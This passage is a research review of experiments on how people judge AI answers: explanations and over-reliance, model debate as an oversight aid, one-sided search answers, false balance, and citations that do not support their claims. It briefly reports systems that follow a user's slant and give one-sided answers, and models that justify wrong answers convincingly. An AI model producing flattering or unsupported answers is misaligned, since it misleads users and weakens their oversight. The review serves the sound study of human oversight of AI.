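The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in how many errors people caught was significant. People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right.

These people may not have been much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may simply have needed less convincing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people on different forms of AI assistance, uses a method called signal detection theory to separate these possibilities. A person's sensitivity is

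$$d'=z(\text{share of right answers accepted})-z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means that the person can't tell right from wrong. A rough calculation from Irons and colleagues' averages gives 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. On these figures, the explanation mostly made people more willing to say yes.

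A warning can make people more or less willing to accept answers, but it can't give them information that the summary leaves out. For complex answers, such as lists and summaries of findings, the full article led to significantly higher accuracy than the explanation did.

The explanations in Irons and colleagues' study were unusually risky to trust because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A tool that really checked the answers would probably mislead people less often.

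*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, along with a verdict and a certainty score from the small model Qwen2.5-14B. They could open two documents the model had used with one click. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, then said what had helped them.

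Participants said the documents were their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. Those who also got a written explanation relied on the documents less, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that the explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

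The placement of the documents may explain part of the difference. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Short documents inside the same window take less effort to check than links to whole websites. The participants also knew they were assessing the system, unlike most people who search for an answer.

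### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers developed the method to help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They usually compare it with a single adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both with GPT-4o on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The models had reference sources and cited them. The 68 participants were chosen so that half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. They judged each claim before and after the exchange, and could question the models during it. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

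| | Debate: accuracy before and after | Single adviser: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The 15.2% improvement reported in the abstract for people with mainstream views is the gap in accuracy between debate and the adviser after the sessions. About half of that gap exists because the adviser made these people less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

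A wrong adviser misled people with mainstream views more easily than sceptics. Among people who started with the right answer and had an adviser who argued against it, 39.5% of those with mainstream views kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. But the study found no significant difference in how much debate helped each group (p = 0.13). The two groups also began with almost the same accuracy, so people's general view of the pandemic apparently did little to predict whether they would judge these particular claims correctly. This makes the experiment a weak test of how well debate works against strong, mistaken beliefs.

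*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten technologies that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. For instance, a participant might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and then have to choose between two statements about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

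Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When groups combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for model judges were mixed.

The gain from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but their figures for this, 50.6% before and 58.4% after, have a p-value of 1.0 and so provide no real evidence of it.

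Both studies support the view that hearing an opponent protects people from an unreliable advocate. Neither had a comparison group that read the sources without the arguments, so they don't show that people judge better after a debate than after reading the sources alone. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, which is a long time to spend on one claim.

### Leaving out a side

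The experiments guaranteed that both sides appeared, but commercial search tools often fail to present both. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems and research assistants, with results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on disputed issues. They were usually worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

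The audit classed an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the position in the question and one against it. By that lenient test, GPT-5's research mode was one-sided on 54.7% of the debate questions, Gemini's on 80.1% and Copilot's on 94.8%. When the same question was asked with the opposite slant, GPT-5's research mode could follow the user's wording and give an equally one-sided answer in the other direction.

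A missing side is hard to notice because nothing in the answer points to it, and checking the citations won't reveal it. To look for one, a reader can ask the question again with the opposite slant or ask for the strongest evidence against the answer.

If a question assumes something false and the evidence clearly refutes it, a one-sided answer that only refutes the assumption may be the best one. The audit's measure can't distinguish such an answer from one that flatters the user.

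### Equal space for unequal evidence

The same measure counts an answer as two-sided even if it has 20 statements on one side and one on the other. It also does not detect the opposite fault, false balance, such as giving a full paragraph each to a careful trial and a careless blog post.

Suppose the passages for "yes" have a combined likelihood ratio of 2, and those for "no" have one of 1/20. Starting from even odds, the probability of "yes" should be 9%. A summary that describes both sides accurately, at the same length and in the same tone, could easily leave a reader near 50%.

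Si and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, since GPT-3.5 wrote similar arguments for both the true and the false answer. When GPT-3.5's own verdict was right, people scored 73% with the two arguments and 79% with the paragraphs. Neither group saw a verdict, so that can't explain the gap, but the gap could be due to chance. The direct evidence that false balance misleads readers of model summaries is therefore weak, though the mechanism is plausible.

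To avoid false balance, a summary has to state how strong the evidence is on each side and why, for example that one study randomised its participants and another relied on participants' memories. Medical reviewers do this by rating the certainty of the evidence. Models often treat weak studies as reliable, so their ratings can be wrong, but a rating still gives the reader a specific judgement to check, unlike a summary that just gives each side equal space.

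### Conclusions that the sources don't support

A summary can present both sides fairly and still end with a conclusion that the passages don't justify. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes models that write balanced answers to questions without a consensus but take a firm position when they act as judges. They tended to answer "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, although results are mixed.

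The problem also affects single sentences. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims, 48% of GPT-5.4's and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, the highest share among the 11.

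As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed relevant throughout, so a reader who glanced at the pages would have had little sign that many claims were unsupported.

These rates probably overstate how often the reports were wrong. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without a link, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain, and a claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it.

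*DeepTRACE* also found unsupported statements, ranging from 12.5% of relevant statements for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The 97.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the audit considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's decisions on support also agreed only moderately with human annotators' decisions (a correlation of 0.62). The audits show that unsupported citations are common, but they don't establish the exact rate for any product.

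Of the three faults, a claim that doesn't appear on its cited page is the easiest for a reader to find, because the reader only has to check that page. Finding a missing side takes a new search, and recognising false balance takes some ability to judge the studies.

### Both sides or a recommendation

Some researchers argue that a system should not recommend an answer. In their alternative, "evaluative AI", the system presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, and the person decides. They hope people will think about the evidence instead of looking for reasons to accept a verdict. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this approach on formal models of argument.

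Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. The hard part was choosing which provision of German criminal law a post violated. One group got a single suggestion with a reason, another got arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. For each person with AI help, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about another, for example by suggesting the law on incitement to crime when the law on hate speech applied.

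When the system was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the correct provision more often than people who saw one suggestion, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when the system was right. It did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people without help.

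The case for a recommendation rests on how often the model is right. Let *p* be that share. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanation with a verdict and the Wikipedia paragraphs give equal accuracy when

$$0.87p+0.35(1-p)=0.79p+0.54(1-p),$$

which gives *p* = 0.70. Above that, people do better on average with the verdict. The same calculation puts the break-even point between the verdict and the paired arguments at 60%. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that people were right in 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong, so an adviser would match debate's 70.1% if it were right about 70% of the time. The agreement between the two studies may be a coincidence, and people might follow a more reliable model more readily, or its rarer errors might be more convincing. Still, many current models exceed 70% on ordinary factual questions, and for those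 a recommendation would probably raise average accuracy.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the correct answer on a fact-checking task, but people's accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 80.0%. Some people rejected the correct advice, and a summary without a recommendation would give them even less reason to change their minds.

However, people who check a model's verdicts are useful for the errors they catch, so average accuracy is the wrong standard for them. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, and people who read its explanations were right 74% of the time, so publishing the verdicts without human review would have been slightly more accurate. Measured by errors caught, an explanation with a verdict was the worst form of help in both Si and colleagues' experiment and Irons and colleagues', and a few well-chosen passages did about as well as anything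 else.

For a quick question with little at stake, it is reasonable to rely on a recommendation from a model with a good record. A person who has to approve a medical summary or a fact-check should see the passages before the verdict. Warren and colleagues describe a technique called cognitive forcing, in which people record their own answer before seeing the system's. This would keep the verdict from shaping how they read the evidence, and they could use any disagreement between the two answers to decide where to look again. It takes more time, and it can't reveal evidence that the search never returned. None of these experiments tested that order with conflicting retrieved passages.
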